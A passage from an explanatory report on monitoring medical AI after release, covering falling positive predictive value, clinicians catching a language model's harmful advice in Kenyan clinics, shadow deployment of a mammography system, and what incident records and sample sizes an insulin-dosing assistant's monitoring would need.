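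Most of this fall happened because fewer veterans went to hospital or died, not because the algorithm had become worse at ranking patients. The share of all veterans who did so fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, but the researchers still counted the tenth with the highest scores as high-risk each year. Even if the algorithm had still caught 48% of the veterans who went to hospital or died, as it did in 2016, its positive predictive value would have fallen to about 14.4%. This may be why retraining it without the inputs that had changed most did not help. Engineers who tracked only positive predictive value could have tried to repair the wrong thing.

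Users may catch some of a system's errors. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, an existing risk was fully removed. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days. Testing the model's answers alone could have revealed the harmful recommendations, but not how many of them the clinicians would reject.

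Acting on a good prediction can also make it look wrong. If a sepsis alarm leads a nurse to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the records will show a false alarm. This problem gets worse as the tool becomes more useful. A shadow deployment avoids it because nobody acts on the tool's scores. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a shadow deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, after the system had done well on 115,973 past mammograms. The new data differed enough from the old that the system needed a new threshold, and the researchers discovered this before the system could affect anyone's care.

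### What monitoring would have to record

To check a prediction, the insulin company has to fix it before release, then count the same kind of error in real use by the same standard. Sebin and Karaman Sebin list what an incident report should contain, and most of it applies to ordinary conversations too:

| Record | What the company could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Number of conversations | The error rate, not just the number of errors |
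| Version of the assistant | Whether the results describe the version it tested |
| User's health conditions and way of measuring blood sugar | Whether the users or equipment differ from those in the test |
| The user's messages and the recommended dose | Whether specialists consider the dose dangerous |
| The dose the user injected | Whether people follow the advice |
| Later blood sugar readings | Whether anyone came to harm |

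The version matters because products change quickly. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. The company should also have specialists score a random sample of conversations, because users complain only about errors they notice.

Suppose the company predicted the earlier rate of 0.975 dangerous doses per 10,000 conversations because it expected 5% of users to have kidney disease. If 15% of the real users have it, the rate will be 1.9 per 10,000, even though the assistant works exactly as it did in the test. With records of users' conditions, the company could see that it had misjudged who would use the product and that retraining on general conversations would help little.

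Detecting the change would take a large sample. In 30,000 conversations, specialists would find about three dangerous doses at the predicted rate and six at the higher one. Even if the prediction were right, they would find six or more about 8% of the time. A sample of 100,000 would usually settle the question, but specialists would need more than 8,000 hours to score it. If failures are rare, the FDA's idea of accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring therefore saves less work than it seems to.

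Few organisations publish their predictions of how a system will perform alongside its results after release. OpenAI has done so for its chatbot's misbehaviour, but most comparisons for medical software come from hospitals and universities. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes the FDA's 2025 draft guidance as saying that makers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", but a plan in a confidential submission does not give outsiders the data to make these comparisons.

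In Europe, providers are legally required to monitor their products, but they depend on users to report problems. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (2025), from the European Society of Radiology, cites a survey in which only 29% of users of such AI considered themselves familiar with the rules on devices and monitoring.

Even the maker's original figures can be hard to get. Wong and colleagues cite an online meeting with two Epic employees as their source for the company's results on the second sepsis model. Epic says 731 hospitals were using that model by August 2025.
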